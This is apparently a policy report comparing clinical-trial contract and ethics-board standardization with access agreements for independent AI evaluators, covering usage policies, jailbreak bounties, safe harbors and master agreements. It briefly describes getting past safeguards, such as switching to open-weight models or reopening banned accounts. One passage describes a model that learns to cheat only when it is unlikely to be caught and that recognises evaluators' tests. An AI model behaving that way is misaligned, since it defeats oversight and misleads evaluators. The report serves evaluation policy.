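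The ACTA probably changed real contracts less than its text suggests, because both sides have to agree to use it. A company that wants a veto can send its own contract, and a small hospital that needs the trial may well sign it. The hospitals with the least bargaining power may therefore benefit least, unless they can use the template's popularity to argue against worse terms. Universities with experienced lawyers may also have gained little freedom, because the ACTA reused wording from earlier compromises and they were probably already getting similar terms, only more slowly.

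This evidence does not replace a comparison of what hospitals published before and after they adopted the ACTA. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed the ACTA's users about days saved and report no such comparison. The three studies of sponsors' control don't provide one either, because they cover trials that ethics committees approved before the ACTA appeared in October 2014. The ACTA may have increased investigators' freedom, reduced it or left it unchanged.

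### Commercial boards review much of the drug research

The best source on the independence of ethics boards is *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). It divides American boards into those affiliated with an institution, such as a university or hospital, and "independent" boards, which have no link to any organisation that conducts or sponsors research. The term "independent" is slightly misleading, because such a board typically belongs to a company whose clients are the people who need its approval.

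Independent boards made up only 2% of the roughly 2,300 boards registered in April 2021, but the share of drug research they reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to FDA records. University boards' share fell from 56% to 42%. FDA officials said pandemic restrictions at universities and hospitals may have affected the figures for the last two years, but independent boards' share had been growing throughout the period.

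Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, so they reviewed about 44% of the drug research in these records. Both grew by merging with and buying other boards.

WCG also has a business interest in standard contracts. Applied Clinical Trials' *WIRB-Copernicus Group Supports Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement* (2015) reports that WCG encouraged the hospitals and clinics in its network to accept the ACTA as their default. WCG's *The ACTA Just Got an Upgrade* advertises a service that helps sites negotiate the revised version. WCG could therefore review a trial's ethics and advise a hospital on its contract for the same trial. This is convenient and may be harmless, but GAO lists such additional services as a possible conflict of interest, because a company may hesitate to refuse a study from a customer that buys several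 services from it.

Another possible conflict is that a board's investors may also own part of the company whose product the board is reviewing. Some of the boards GAO interviewed said they bar members from holding shares in the board's parent company, keep sales staff out of meetings, or prevent investors from seeing which studies are under review. Ten of the 11 organisations had procedures for conflicts of this kind. But GAO chose a small sample and relied largely on the boards' own accounts. No federal rule requires such procedures, and some experts GAO consulted said there is little evidence that the recommended precautions lead to more ethical decisions.

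University boards have conflicts of interest too, because a university earns money from the trials its own board approves. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, which found that 25% of those with a conflict had voted on a study in which they had an interest. A hospital that switches from its own board to a commercial one therefore exchanges one set of conflicts for another.

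Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that an emphasis on profit or speed could lead boards with private equity owners to pay less attention to possible harm. Others saw advantages in these boards, such as well-trained staff and paid members who meet every week. University boards depend largely on unpaid volunteers with other jobs. In a press release, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023), one of the senators who had requested the investigation, treated the private equity takeover as having worsened conflicts and gaps in oversight. GAO more cautiously presented harm to participants as a concern that people had raised, and found that nobody had a good way to measure it.

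### Inspectors mostly check procedures

Two agencies inspect ethics boards. The FDA covers research on the products it regulates, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research funded by the health department. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year, reaching roughly 13% of the organisations it oversees. An FDA inspector reads the board's procedures, its minutes and at most three study plans.

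OHRP inspects boards much more closely, but very rarely. Its teams of eight to ten people read the files of 30 to 50 studies and attend one or two board meetings. It completed about seven inspections a year, covering less than 1% of the boards it oversees. In each of the two years before the pandemic, it completed only one routine inspection. The office also believed until 2018 that its authority over independent boards was unclear. It finished its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations, but one inspection can't show how common violations are at the others.

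The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections overall and 7% of those at independent boards. This could mean that independent boards are somewhat worse, but the most common faults in the FDA's warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which don't show whether a board's decisions were sound. The agencies also choose whom to inspect partly from the number of studies each board reports, and those numbers are unreliable. One organisation with eight boards had reported its total number of studies for each board.

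The boards' own measurements have a similar weakness. Nine of the 11 organisations in GAO's sample collected performance data, mostly on the number of reviews, turnaround times, compliance with the rules and customer satisfaction, which is poorly suited to judging a board that sometimes has to refuse its customers' requests.

Neither the FDA nor OHRP has ever assessed whether the boards' reviews protect participants. The health department's inspector general recommended developing ways to measure this in 1998, and when GAO repeated the advice 25 years later, the department agreed. The long delay is partly due to the difficulty of isolating a board's effect. An ethics board is only one of several safeguards, so if nobody gets hurt in a trial, the reason could be the board, the doctors or luck.

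Experts may also disagree about what a good review would have found. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 American sites compared two ranges of oxygen levels for premature babies, both within accepted guidelines. Babies in the lower range had less eye disease but a significantly higher death rate. In 2013, OHRP concluded that the ethics board at the lead university had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. It then suspended enforcement while it worked out guidance on which risks count as reasonably foreseeable, and was still finalising that guidance in January 2023.

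### Could a sponsor choose a lenient board?

Under a single-board rule, a company no longer has to satisfy the board of every hospital whose patients it wants to enroll. If the company can choose the board, it can take its next trial elsewhere when a board proves too strict. If companies move their trials from strict boards to lenient ones, the average review will become more lenient over time, even if nobody acts improperly.

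GAO tested something close to this in 2009, when its investigators invented a medical device and contacted three independent boards. One board approved a study of the device. It later agreed to stop taking new FDA-regulated studies, and then closed. A sponsor that can choose its board needs only one approval, so the other two boards would not have been much protection, even if they were strict. Three boards are a tiny sample, and the market has changed a great deal since, but this still tests a board's judgement more directly than inspecting its minutes does.

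A single board may also know less about what happens after it approves a study. Four of the five affiliated organisations in GAO's sample routinely visited studies at their own institutions, or had their compliance staff do so. All four also served as the single board for other institutions, but none routinely visited the studies there. Some said they expected local staff to monitor the research and report problems. This is one of the few concrete signs that single review can reduce checking, although local staff may do the job just as well. Some experts also told GAO that hospitals have no way to assess how effective an outside board is.

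Single-board rules cannot be the main reason commercial boards have grown, because the boards were already growing well before the NIH policy took effect in 2018. The existing rules also mostly did not apply to the drug research in the FDA's records, since most of it was commercial. The FDA's unfinished rule for company-funded trials would have a larger effect.

Supporters of single review reply that many boards do not necessarily protect people better than one, and cite Jerry Menikoff's warning that repeated review dilutes responsibility. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* adds that it was never clear whether a full review at every site improved protection. People from organisations that promote single review helped write that paper, but opponents have not shown a measured benefit of repeated review either. The oxygen trial took place when separate reviews were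 still normal, so several boards presumably read its plan, but there was still a dispute over its consent forms.

The strength of this reply depends on how much less carefully boards read when they share the work. Suppose ten boards review the same flawed plan and each has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one will notice is 97%. But if each board relies on the others and its chance falls to 5%, the combined chance is only 40%, and a single board with a 60% chance would do better. Even if one of the ten notices the flaw, it may protect only its own hospital's patients unless the sponsor changes the plan everywhere. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

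### Measures that would have shown a loss

Researchers could have tested for a loss of independence in several ways, some of which would have been fairly cheap.

| Measure | Possible sign of a loss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of finished trials published within two years, by type of contract | Less publication under the template | Sponsors that accept the template may differ from those that refuse it |
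| Drafts before and after the sponsor's review | Unfavourable findings disappear or become vaguer | Hospitals and sponsors keep drafts private |
| Refusals and major changes per study, before and after single review | Boards object less often | Better study plans would have the same effect |
| New submissions after a refusal | Sponsors find a more lenient board | Boards would have to share records of refusals |
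| Surveys of participants | Fewer people understood the risks when they joined | A distant board may have no contact details for them |
| Invented study plans with deliberate faults | Boards that sponsors choose miss more faults | Boards may recognise the test |

The first measure would be the easiest to apply to contracts. Public registers list when many trials finished, and hospitals know which of their trials used the ACTA, so researchers would mainly need to match the two and search for publications. Where possible, they should compare trials from the same sponsor, because a company that readily accepts the ACTA may also be more willing to publish.

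The most convincing test of ethics boards would be to send them all the same invented study plan. Researchers could give twenty commercial boards and twenty university boards a plan with five serious faults and count how many each board found. GAO lists this among several ideas that experts have proposed but hardly anyone has tried. Single review is already compulsory for federally funded research, so it is too late for a before-and-after comparison there. For company-funded trials, researchers could still run the test before the FDA issues its final rule and repeat it a few years later.

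## Can evaluators work without a negotiated agreement?

Evaluators who limit themselves to released AI models can usually work without negotiating an agreement, because anyone can test a model that is already on sale. In most cases they still have to accept terms, but the developer wrote those in advance for everyone. A hospital, by contrast, cannot test an experimental drug unless the company supplies it.

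| Route | What the evaluator accepts | Earliest start | Publication | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Usage policy; risk of suspension | Same day | No approval needed | Unreleased models, training, internal use |
| Open-weight model | The model's licence; hardware costs | Once the model is running | No approval needed | Training records, internal use, closed models |
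| Researcher access programme | An application; the usual usage policy | Weeks or months | The programme's publication policy, if it has one | Usually the same as with an ordinary account |
| Bug bounty | Rules on scope and disclosure, sometimes an NDA | Same day if public, after selection if private | Timing agreed with the developer, subject to any NDA | Anything outside the listed scope |
| Safe harbor | Conditions on good faith and disclosure | Same day, if the developer offers one | Depends on the disclosure rules | Adds legal protection but no access |

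### Ordinary accounts

Anthropic tells researchers that they can use its public models immediately by opening an account, without contacting the company. But opening an account means accepting a contract. For Anthropic's apps, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the company's acceptable use rules part of that contract.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to every user, including those who reach the models through software. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. Without prior authorization from Anthropic, the policy forbids jailbreaking, or prompting a model into answers that its safeguards should block. Anthropic may slow down, suspend or close an account if it suspects a violation, and a banned user may not open another one. An evaluator therefore needs permission to measure how easily Claude's safeguards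 fail, but not to measure how well Claude writes software.

The safeguards can also make it harder to measure what a model can do. Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that its Claude Fable models would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development. A biologist who used a public account to test how much Fable could help someone make a pathogen would therefore mostly find their questions blocked.

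The policy's general rules do not require Anthropic's approval for a research paper. But a paper that describes a successful jailbreak is good evidence that its authors broke the rules. If Anthropic then closes their accounts, they cannot repeat the test on the next model.

### Open-weight models and METR's own list

With an open-weight model, the evaluator downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, so the developer cannot suspend the evaluator, read the test questions or change the model halfway through a study. In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. According to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published by the disclosure group disclose.io in August 2026, commercial developers' safeguards blocked the investigators' first attempts to analyse the attack with AI, so they switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.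 They were using the model as a tool, not evaluating it, but an evaluator whose prompts look alarming could run into the same safeguards.

METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. It marks 12 as partnerships with developers and three as having "no company involvement". All three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, and METR published them between February and June 2025. Every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model was a partnership, so the list includes no example of METR evaluating a leading American model on its own.

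Both kinds of report can estimate the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, but METR's estimates for DeepSeek and Qwen lacked assurances like those OpenAI gave about GPT-5. If a DeepSeek or Qwen model failed a task, it might have lacked the ability, or METR might not have found the right way to draw it out. Without the developer's help, an evaluator can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but has more trouble ruling out a higher one.

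Partnerships also let METR report on some misbehaviour inside OpenAI, but only with the company's approval. DeepSeek and Qwen, by contrast, had no say over what METR wrote about them.

### Research credits can take longer than a negotiation

Several developers give researchers free use of their models on fixed terms. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for publicly available models (*Researcher Access Program FAQ*). It reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants typically receive credits four to six weeks after the review. Someone who applies at a random time would wait an average of about 45 days for the review and another 35 for the credits, or 80 days in all. By comparison, OpenAI announced agreements with its four embedded evaluators within 65 days of Altman's pledge.

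That comparison is a little unfair, because a researcher who has $1,000 can buy the credits and start the same day. Anthropic makes this point to applicants for its AI for Science programme, which reviews applications monthly and gives up to $20,000 in credits for six months. Delays in these programmes matter mainly to researchers who cannot afford to buy credits.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for outside researchers do not protect them from suspension. Anthropic tells red-teamers in its programme that they are not exempt from its usage policy, and that it will act if too many of their prompts break the rules. OpenAI lists misuse and red teaming among the subjects it wants researchers to study, but it holds researchers to its usual policies and advises anyone suspended by mistake to appeal. It also asks applicants to read its policy on sharing and publication before they apply.

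Fixed terms can leave important points unsettled. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programmes, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic. Six did not state how long access would last, and five to seven, depending on how the terms are read, did not state who was liable for how the access was used.

The researcher's own institution can also cause a delay. Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace for a research team at an American university, but staff there had to consult the IT department before acquiring any AI tool, even a free one. Eighteen days after asking for a decision, Lavinda had received only an automated ticket. This is one case, but it resembles what happened at hospitals that accepted a single ethics board and then delayed studies with their own internal checks.

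A developer that supplies the credits can also stop supplying them. For this reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) treats credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, but counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own. In the twelve African evaluation projects it covers, teams that designed their tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access were never more than partly independent. Such a team may be free to publish its current results but unable to test the developer's next model.

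Fixed terms have occasionally covered access to unreleased models. OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) barred researchers from sharing their access or training other models on the outputs, and allowed OpenAI to read their prompts and withdraw access without notice. The terms added only a few sentences to OpenAI's ordinary business contract. An evaluator who needed training records or a model without safeguards would still have had to negotiate, but the example suggests that developers can let outsiders send prompts to an unreleased model without negotiating with each of them.

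### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws. Most began with ordinary software security, but OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty in March for safety risks and abuse that do not count as security flaws. SecurityWeek reports that the bounty covers products that act on a user's behalf, such as OpenAI's browser and coding agent. Jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information do not qualify, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI runs a separate bounty for biological risks, which requires an application and an NDA.

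Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers from its main bounty and asks people to report them by email. It has also run invitation-only bounties for jailbreaks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one that offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, against a safety system Anthropic had not yet released. Researchers can therefore test safeguards through a bounty before public release, if the developer invites them.

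The disclosure rules suit software better than evaluation. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's policy is to support researchers' right to publish flaws but ask them to coordinate the timing. The policy also limits researchers to the minimum testing needed to prove that a flaw exists. One successful attempt is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, but an evaluator may need 500 attempts to estimate how often it fails.

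Bounties are a good way to find flaws, but they are also a poor way to show that a model is safe, because a lack of findings is hard to interpret. People who fail rarely file a report, so a count of three valid jailbreaks doesn't show whether ten people tried or ten thousand.

### The proposal for a safe harbor

Researchers who test safeguards without permission risk more than losing their accounts. In 2024 a group of academics led from Stanford and MIT reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. None of the companies fully protected independent safety research, and the protections they did offer mostly covered traditional security flaws (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for better protections.

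The group proposed that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to suspend or slow down the accounts of researchers the developer has vetted.

In the United States, a researcher who breaks a company's terms of service has broken a contract. The company might also argue that forbidden tests count as unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer misuse. Klyman and colleagues point out that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers, but its policy gives researchers no enforceable right and does not stop a company from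 suing. The policy may also not cover tests for problems such as discrimination, which are not obviously security research.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, is less of a threat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes a 2024 ruling in which the Copyright Office concluded that three common techniques do not by themselves violate the section: jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on the number of requests. The office refused to create an exemption for AI research, partly because it thought these techniques did not need one. A researcher who opens a second Claude account after a ban therefore probably does not violate Section 1201, but does violate Anthropic's policy.

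### Could attackers claim the same protection?

Developers can object that a criminal caught extracting dangerous instructions would claim to be doing research. Klyman and colleagues reply that researchers would lose the protection if they broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules, and that a court could examine their conduct afterwards. This answers the objection fairly well when the protection is a promise not to sue. Someone who sold the instructions would have trouble proving good faith, and a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to deter a person planning a serious crime.

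Leaving the question to a court works less well for a promise not to suspend accounts. The developer has to decide while the prompts are arriving, and if the user is making a weapon, a court's finding a year later comes too late. In draft guidance in 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledged that developers may be unable to distinguish security research from misuse without more context.

Klyman and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing researchers in advance, or at least reviewing disputed suspensions, with help from credible third parties. Reviewing researchers in advance would probably work, but they would again have to apply and wait, and the developer might again choose its own critics.

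Developers have mostly moved towards vetting users. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that let approved users get adjusted safeguards. Approval can come with unfavourable terms. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, customers must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone misuses their credentials, and OpenAI can change the terms by posting an update online.

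### Who had adopted a safe harbor by late 2026?

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, released a standard text for AI safe harbors in January, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, gives them a limited exemption from its terms of service, and agrees to confirm that they acted in good faith if somebody else sues them.

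The text covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank adopted it for a chatbot built on another company's model, the bank could not authorize research on the model itself. The text also contains no explicit promise to keep a researcher's account open, although the exemption from the terms of service might have that effect.

No leading AI developer appears to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but in a May 2026 record of a disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) had closed, the entry for the security safe harbor is positive and the AI safe harbor entry is blank. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic had little reason to update a closed programme. In its main bounty, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, so a researcher would not know whether they were protected until after the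 test.

Some developers have made smaller changes. According to Klyman and colleagues, OpenAI saw a draft of their review and then extended its existing safe harbor to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic safety research. Cohere allowed people to attack its models through its API if they disclosed what they found, but it made no explicit legal promise.

Legislatures have done less. The disclose.io review covered ten state bills on advanced AI as of August 2026, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten protects independent testers, and neither does a bill in Congress that would override many state AI laws. According to the review, the new laws could make developers slightly more cautious, because a company with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to block suspicious prompts from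 researchers.

Developers can act without waiting for legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they publish explicit permission to test, provide a channel for reporting many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate. Researchers would then not have to negotiate individually. A developer could instead put a safe harbor into each evaluator's contract, but Charnock and colleagues warn that this could make those contracts more complex and expensive to negotiate.

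### A question that no public account can answer

Suppose an evaluator gives a released model 1,000 opportunities to cheat on a programming task, and it never does. Training may have removed the tendency to cheat, or the developer may have penalised the model whenever a monitor caught it cheating, so that it learned to cheat only when detection seemed unlikely. If the model recognises the evaluator's tests, the evaluator will see no cheating in either case.

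To learn what the developer rewarded during training, an evaluator would need the training records and earlier checkpoints. Another thousand tests might catch a mistake by the model, but they cannot provide this information. METR proposes examining the records and checkpoints together with misbehaviour inside the company, to find out whether training has suppressed the evidence of a worse problem. Having the weights would help somewhat, because the evaluator could study the model's internal workings or retrain it, but the weights do not include a record of training. A safe harbor would protect the evaluator from a lawsuit over the tests, but it would not make them more informative.

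If a developer uses a model only internally, an evaluator cannot run any tests on it or examine its training without the developer's cooperation, either under a contract or because a law requires it.

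## Which standardization steps would carry over to AI evaluation?

AI developers and evaluators could copy six steps from clinical research, each of which could save some time: a standard NDA, a master agreement, a template for many parties, a shared security check, parallel work under one coordinator, and terms fixed by law. But evaluators have very little contract wording to start from, because governments, researchers and companies have mostly described what good access looks like. They have written far less about who may publish the results or who settles a dispute, and lawyers can spend weeks on those points.

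The US government already has standing agreements with developers. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, created a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The table compares these arrangements with the main proposals.

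| Document | What it covers | Does it fix contract terms? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements, announced by NIST | Government testing before and after release | Yes, but the announcement gives no wording or publication terms |
| Executive Order 14409 | Early government access to some models | Only the length of access, for developers who volunteer |
| Access levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* | How much of a model an evaluator can see | No, but a contract could refer to them |
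| Security framework by Hurel and colleagues | Ways to protect a model during evaluation | It lists subjects for clauses, without wording |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Access, independence, disputes and reports | No, but it calls for standard terms |
| AEF-1 | Minimum conditions for an evaluation | Not by itself, though drafters can write its conditions into a contract |
| OpenAI's evaluation playbook | Test design and reporting | No |

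The access levels would be the easiest part to put into a contract. The EU's code of practice lets "appropriate" access mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and *Expanding External Access* proposes a level for each. Level 1 gives black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update. Level 2 gives grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability. Level 3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for instance when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. A contract could then specify "level 2 for twenty business days". However, these levels are the paper's own interpretation of the code, and they do not cover publication, so an evaluator with level 3 access could still need the developer's approval to publish.

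### An NDA for the first conversation

The clinical evidence for a standard NDA is weak. In one small comparison, a master confidentiality agreement saved about five business days. AI evaluators might gain more, because they can't discuss an unreleased model until they have signed an NDA. Developers seem to use their own NDAs, and there appears to be no common one for evaluators.

One obstacle is that the existing NDAs are too broad. The one OpenAI excerpted in 2025 restricts what researchers may publish about model versions that the company never releases. An evaluator could sign such an NDA as a formality and give up publication rights, its most important ones, before the two sides have discussed any tests.

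A standard NDA would be quicker to sign, and much safer, if it covered only the first conversation. It could protect the model's existence, launch date and rough abilities, and the evaluator's ideas for tests, while leaving the results to the access agreement. This NDA might fit on one page, but the one-page form at the University of Kansas Cancer Center still took nearly five weeks, so both sides would also need someone with the authority to sign it promptly.

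### Master agreements with an add-on for each model

Two American studies found that hospitals and companies with a master agreement settled contract terms about a month sooner, though trials did not clearly start any earlier. Master agreements suit AI evaluation well because a few evaluators repeatedly test models from a few developers. If four developers each released four models a year and wanted five evaluators to test every model, they would need to negotiate 80 separate contracts a year. With master agreements, they would negotiate 20 contracts, one for each pair of developer and evaluator, and fill in a short form for each of the 80 evaluations.

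CAISI's agreements operate at roughly this scale. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST doesn't report start-up times, so it's unclear how much time the agreements saved.

Each add-on would name the model versions, access level, safeguards, dates and staff. It should also state the computing budget. OpenAI's playbook cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. A developer that supplied only a tenth of the computing could make its model look considerably safer than it is without changing the publication clause.

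Publication terms belong in the master agreement, not in the add-on. Otherwise a developer could offer generous terms for harmless models and tighten them for a worrying one. The developer could still refuse to sign an add-on for the worrying model, since a master agreement normally doesn't oblige anyone to start a particular project. The evaluator would need the right to tell the public about that refusal, much as Transluce is allowed to publish the access requests that OpenAI turns down.

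The agreements would also have to be shorter than in clinical research, where they typically last three to five years, because a clause drafted for chatbots may make little sense for agents that work unsupervised for days. A one-year agreement that renews unless somebody objects would give both sides a regular chance to fix such clauses. Even a standing agreement may have to be renegotiated when one side wants something different, as happened when CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships because the commerce secretary had issued new directives.

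CAISI's experience also shows that good access does not guarantee public findings, and that a contract with a developer cannot protect a government tester from its own government. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff, who work for the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

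### Twenty contracts or nine signatures

Users of the ACTA, the many-party template for clinical trials, reported saving 40 to 55 days, although part of that is probably because the template was used more in negotiations that were already easy. AI evaluators have no comparable template to sign. The closest equivalent is AEF-1, whose conditions include enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated, freedom for the evaluator to choose its methods, and payment that does not depend on the results.

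If four developers each want to work with the same five evaluators, they need 4 × 5 = 20 bilateral contracts. If they all join one template, as hospitals join SMART IRB, they need only 4 + 5 = 9 signatures. The advantage grows with the number of parties, since a sixth evaluator would add one signature to the template instead of negotiating four more contracts.

This advantage shrinks quickly if each developer adds its own exceptions, because every evaluator then has to negotiate with every developer again. The next table uses invented figures in which a separate contract takes 40 hours of legal work for both sides combined, and each party spends 20 hours reading the template.

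| Arrangement | Calculation | Legal work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts | 20 × 40 | 800 hours |
| Template without exceptions | 9 × 20 | 180 hours |
| Template with exceptions that take each pair 10 hours | 180 + 20 × 10 | 380 hours |
| Template with exceptions that take each pair 30 hours | 180 + 20 × 30 | 780 hours |

The template saves almost no time if the exceptions are heavy. If writing it took 500 hours, even the version with light exceptions would take 880 hours in total, more than the separate contracts, and would save time only as new parties joined or old contracts came up for renewal.

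The figure of 20 contracts is a best case for the template because it assumes that every evaluator works with every developer, and not all of them do. If only eight of the 20 possible pairs wanted to work together, they would need eight contracts, fewer than the nine signatures under the template. The template would still save legal work, because reading a familiar text is easier than negotiating a new one, but it would reduce the total from 320 hours to 180, rather than from 800 to 180. Fewer hours of legal work also don't translate directly into fewer days of waiting. An evaluator about to miss a launch needs one contract, and the other 19 affect its wait only if the same lawyer is handling several of them.

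Allowing changes to only certain clauses would preserve most of the time saved. Developers could, for instance, change the governing law or the liability cap, but not the publication terms. Hospitals already use the modified ACTA in much this way.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests another way to reduce the paperwork. A lead auditor signs the main contract and brings in specialists through "flow-down" agreements, which pass its main terms on to subcontractors. If one of the five evaluators led every project, the group would need four contracts with developers and four with the other evaluators, eight in all. But all five would be bound by whatever publication terms the lead accepted, and a developer that fell out with the lead could lose, or get rid of, all of them at once.

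### One security check for several developers

In clinical research, a single ethics board usually decided faster than separate boards did, but hospitals' own checks often used up the time saved. The closest counterpart in AI would be for several developers to accept the same security check of an evaluator. With four developers, five evaluators would then need five checks instead of 20.

Hurel and colleagues worked with 39 experts, including people from AI developers, and recommend that evaluators pass a security assessment before receiving any access. They also propose joint security standards, accounts that expire automatically and a duty to report breaches. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers. An independent body could combine the security assessment with tiered accreditation by inspecting an evaluator's devices, staff screening and data storage,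 then certifying it for a certain depth of access. Hurel and colleagues rate modifying a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access and ordinary querying as one of the least risky, so an evaluator that only sends prompts shouldn't need the most demanding certificate.

Liability is probably the main obstacle to developers relying on a certifier's check of an evaluator. If the evaluator leaks a model's weights, the developer's loss of a large investment would far exceed the certifier's loss of reputation. A sensible security team will therefore want to repeat at least part of the check, much as hospitals kept reviewing studies that another board had approved. The certificate would save time only if developers agreed in advance which parts not to repeat.

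The criteria also have to be public. Under Executive Order 14409, officials choose the trusted partners without published criteria, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write them. Secret criteria would be worse for evaluators than for most companies, because a developer or agency could reject a critical evaluator on "security grounds" without explaining why. For the same reason, the certifier should assess security separately from conflicts of interest, and should not let developers decide who is independent enough to evaluate them.

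Some organisations have already passed demanding checks. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models for the government. These centres have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, and their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They could probably start sooner than a new nonprofit. But they depend on the government, and the Federation acknowledges that adding another assessor would take more time.

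*Expanding External Access* warns that an evaluator working for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and a shared check makes this problem more pressing. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to "clean teams", a practice from company mergers in which the people who see secrets take no part in decisions where those secrets could create a conflict. Evaluators could adapt this by using a separate team for each developer, but small organisations would struggle to staff it. METR, for example, has roughly 35 employees, and four teams the size of its team at Anthropic would take up 24 of them.

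### Starting several tasks at once

In a non-randomized comparison, hospitals opened fastest for trials that combined a parallel timetable with a coordinator. AI developers could adopt both without reaching an agreement with their rivals. *Expanding External Access* recommends a liaison, who could serve as the coordinator.

Suppose the contract takes 30 days, the security check takes 20, and account set-up takes 10. Set-up cannot begin until the first two are complete. The next table shows how many days each reform would save.

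| Change | Days until testing |
|---|---|
| Everything in sequence | 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 |
| Contract and security check at the same time | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Template cuts the contract to 10 days, everything still in sequence | 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 |
| Template, with contract and security check at the same time | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| The same, with a reusable certificate that takes 2 days to confirm | 10 + 10 = 20 |

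In this example, a better timetable saves as much time as a template that eliminates two-thirds of the negotiation. The timetable also doesn't affect what the evaluator may publish, which is a good reason to try it first.

Coordination could still fail if the coordinator has no authority. The safety team may want the evaluation badly, but the lawyers and security engineers may report to other managers who are preparing a launch, and a coordinator who can only send reminders won't change those managers' priorities. Starting early also wastes some work when the two sides never reach an agreement, but a few days of unnecessary vetting seem acceptable. If the two sides disagree about access during the work, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends quick escalation and independent mediation, so that a dispute over one document does not stop the rest of the work.

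### Terms fixed by law

Mandatory contracts have worked best in clinical research when governments also limited what else the parties could negotiate, as France did with costs and Britain did during the pandemic.

AI laws do not yet go this far, since neither the Illinois audit requirement nor the EU's code supplies a contract. The European Commission has, however, drafted a regulation on how its own evaluations and enforcement proceedings under the AI Act would work. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the initiative in April 2026 in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). Such rules could show evaluators what a workable procedure looks like, but an evaluator whom a developer invites voluntarily would presumably still have to negotiate a contract.

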